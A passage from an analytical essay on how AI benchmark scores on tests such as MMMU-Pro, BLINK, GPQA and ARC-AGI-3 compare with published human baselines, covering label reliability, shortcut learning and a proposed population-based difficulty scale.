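Millière and Rathkopf would object to treating every non-human method as a fault, a habit they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that adds numbers by a general procedure can add, even if people use another procedure, whereas one that looks up memorised sums can't, because it would fail on new ones. On this view, a rule that depends on the numbers assigned to colours is a weakness because it would break if someone renumbered the colours, not because people wouldn't think of it. The best test would be new grids on which the intended rule and the shortcut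 give different answers.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like" systems. A system is human-level if its accuracy matches people's, and human-like if it also shares their patterns of error, uncertainty and disagreement. Equal accuracy therefore supports only the claim that a system is human-level. Testing whether it is human-like requires comparing answers item by item. In HumanVQA, no model agreed with a human majority as closely as people agreed with one another under guided search.

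### Scores above the human figure

A model can beat a human score that was low for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a small screen or a hurried test. The human score can also be low because the people tested disagreed with the annotators who labelled the data.

Ying and colleagues measured how often people agree with the recorded answers in nine text benchmarks on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and social situations. They took 30 questions from each and collected answers from 117 people. On average, people agreed with the recorded answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions but 45% for a task about supportive language, where guessing would give 50%. In that task, the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." had the label "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

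A model that had learned to reproduce these labels would score 100%, 30 points above people. Calling this superhuman moral judgement would be strange, because the only standard of correctness for such questions is people's judgements.

The study doesn't show that human scores on image benchmarks are equally unreliable. It deliberately used subjective topics, and participants rated each option on a sliding scale, which may have produced different answers from a simple choice. Counting boats is less subjective, but the problem could affect BLINK's art-style and visual similarity items, where people also have to judge likeness.

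The human figure can also be too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. MMMU's figure for the best human expert is somewhat inflated in this way, because it pools the top students in 30 subjects.

How much these problems matter depends on the size of the lead. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the average score of experts in the relevant fields as about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a text-only test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's page introducing GPT-6 Astra reports that the model scored 96.0%. A few wrong labels or tired experts would not remove a lead of about 26 points, but a two-point lead could disappear with a different choice of students.

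### Recent scores beside the published human figures

The table sets recent model scores beside the published human results that come closest to matching them.

| Benchmark | Model | Model score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, validation items | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4 | 95.67 (the benchmark's authors) |
| MMMU | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 86 | 82.6 (middle students), 88.6 (top students) |
| MMMU | Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 | 82.6, 88.6 |
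| MMMU-Pro, in OpenAI's run | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.8, 85.4 (both estimated for ten options) |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.64 | 82.1 (middle students, on 577 of the questions) |

The BLINK score comes from Wizwand's leaderboard. Qwen's score is from AI Stats, which collects scores that laboratories publish, and Gemini's 92.8% is cited in the BabyVision paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which also gives 84.6% when the model could use tools.

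Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may have closed the gap with humans on BLINK, but OpenAI's launch pages for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't report BLINK scores, and the Astra page also omits MMMU-Pro. Laboratories tend to drop a benchmark once it no longer shows progress, so they may stop reporting scores before it is clear whether models match people.

How GPT-5.6 Sol compares with humans on MMMU-Pro depends on who ran the test. Vals AI gives it 88.84%, nearly six points more than OpenAI does, and the other three OpenAI models in both sources also score six or seven points higher in Vals AI's runs. Much of the gap is probably due to Vals AI using four answer options per question instead of the benchmark's usual ten. If OpenAI used ten, its score puts GPT-5.6 Sol above the estimate for the middle students and below the one for the top students.

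Vals AI says that leading models have slightly passed the upper bound of human experts. Six of its 93 entries score above that bound of 88.6%, led by Claude Fable 5.1. But the human figure comes from the original MMMU, not from MMMU-Pro's filtered questions. Both the model and human scores also have sampling error, so a two-point lead could be due to chance.

A better-matched comparison favours the models more. On the 577 questions left after filtering, with their original options, the middle students scored 82.1%. If the original options helped the top students as much as the middle ones, the top students probably scored about 86% or 87%. Claude Fable 5.1 would then be about four points ahead of the top students and more than eight ahead of the middle ones. Vals AI's conclusion is therefore probably right, even though it relies on the wrong human figure.

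The high scores are also evidence about the quality of the labels. GPT-5.2 rejected 420 of the 1,730 items. Even if Claude Fable 5.1 answered every other item correctly, it would have to match the recorded answer on 61% of the rejected ones to reach 90.64%. Either the model has learned many wrong answers or, more likely, GPT-5.2 rejected many good items.

A score above the human figure on MMMU-Pro shows that a model can answer more of the benchmark's college exam questions than pooled final-year students with textbooks. It doesn't show how much the images contributed, because language models keep getting better at answering exam questions without them. It is also weak evidence about other visual skills, such as those BabyVision tests.

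Yue and colleagues called a high MMMU score necessary but insufficient for an expert-level AI. "Necessary" may be too strong. If expert-level means as capable as a working professional, a model could presumably qualify without a top score on student exams.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This claim is more careful than most because it compares people and the model level by level and is limited to the benchmark. OpenAI ran Astra with its own software, which changes two settings, so the result partly reflects that set-up.

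### Whether benchmarks need a human line

Many researchers could reply that this asks too much of a benchmark. Romero and colleagues, who favour human comparisons, point out that AI evaluation grew out of machine learning, which aimed to compare the expected performance of competing methods. For that purpose, a benchmark only has to rank models correctly and show whether new ones improve. The human score then shows that the task is possible and roughly how much room for improvement is left.

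A simple model from Esposito and Zhang helps to show why this reply has force. They write the score of system $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + \xi_i + \frac{\epsilon_i}{B}$$

where $q_i$ is its true quality, $\xi_i$ is a systematic bias, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, and $B$ is the validity of the benchmark, which falls as models outgrow the items. The difference between two systems is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (\xi_1 - \xi_2) + \frac{\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2}{B}$$

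If two models gain equally from the same shortcuts, their biases cancel and the ranking is still reliable. This fits the finding that the order of models hardly changed when MMGist removed two thirds of its items. Biases are much less likely to cancel between a model and a person, because answering from the wording helps models more than people, and a small screen hurts only people. A benchmark can therefore rank models reliably even if its measure of the gap between models and people is unreliable.

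In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability, so a benchmark becomes less useful for ranking systems as they pass most of its items. The top 15 entries on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro list are within 3.1 points of each other, and each score has a standard deviation of about one point. Vals AI has stopped running new models on MMMU-Pro.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a task that people now do. Romero and colleagues consider the human comparison essential for deciding when AI can automate work and for informing policymakers. In practice, benchmark papers seem to rely on it too, since they use the human score to claim that models lack an ability or have closed the gap with humans. A rough human score can support such claims when the gap is wide, but not when it is two points.

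Romero and colleagues propose replacing the single line with a scale. They rate how much of each ability an item demands, such as reasoning or knowledge, and estimate the share $p$ of the world's population that could answer it. The item's level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $B$ is now the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. A model's level on an ability would then stand for a share of humanity instead of the average of whichever students took the test. It would also carry over when a harder benchmark replaces an old one, whereas a human score for the old questions would not.

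The calibration to the world population uses data from school tests, cognitive tests and a health study, whose participants don't represent that population. A language model therefore receives each item, the success rate in the group tested and a description of both populations, and estimates the worldwide rate. When the method was checked by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, the best version made small errors. The worldwide estimates can't be checked in the same way, because no test of the whole world exists. The calibration also leaves out every question that needs a picture, so it can't yet show where a VLM's visual abilities would fall on the scale.
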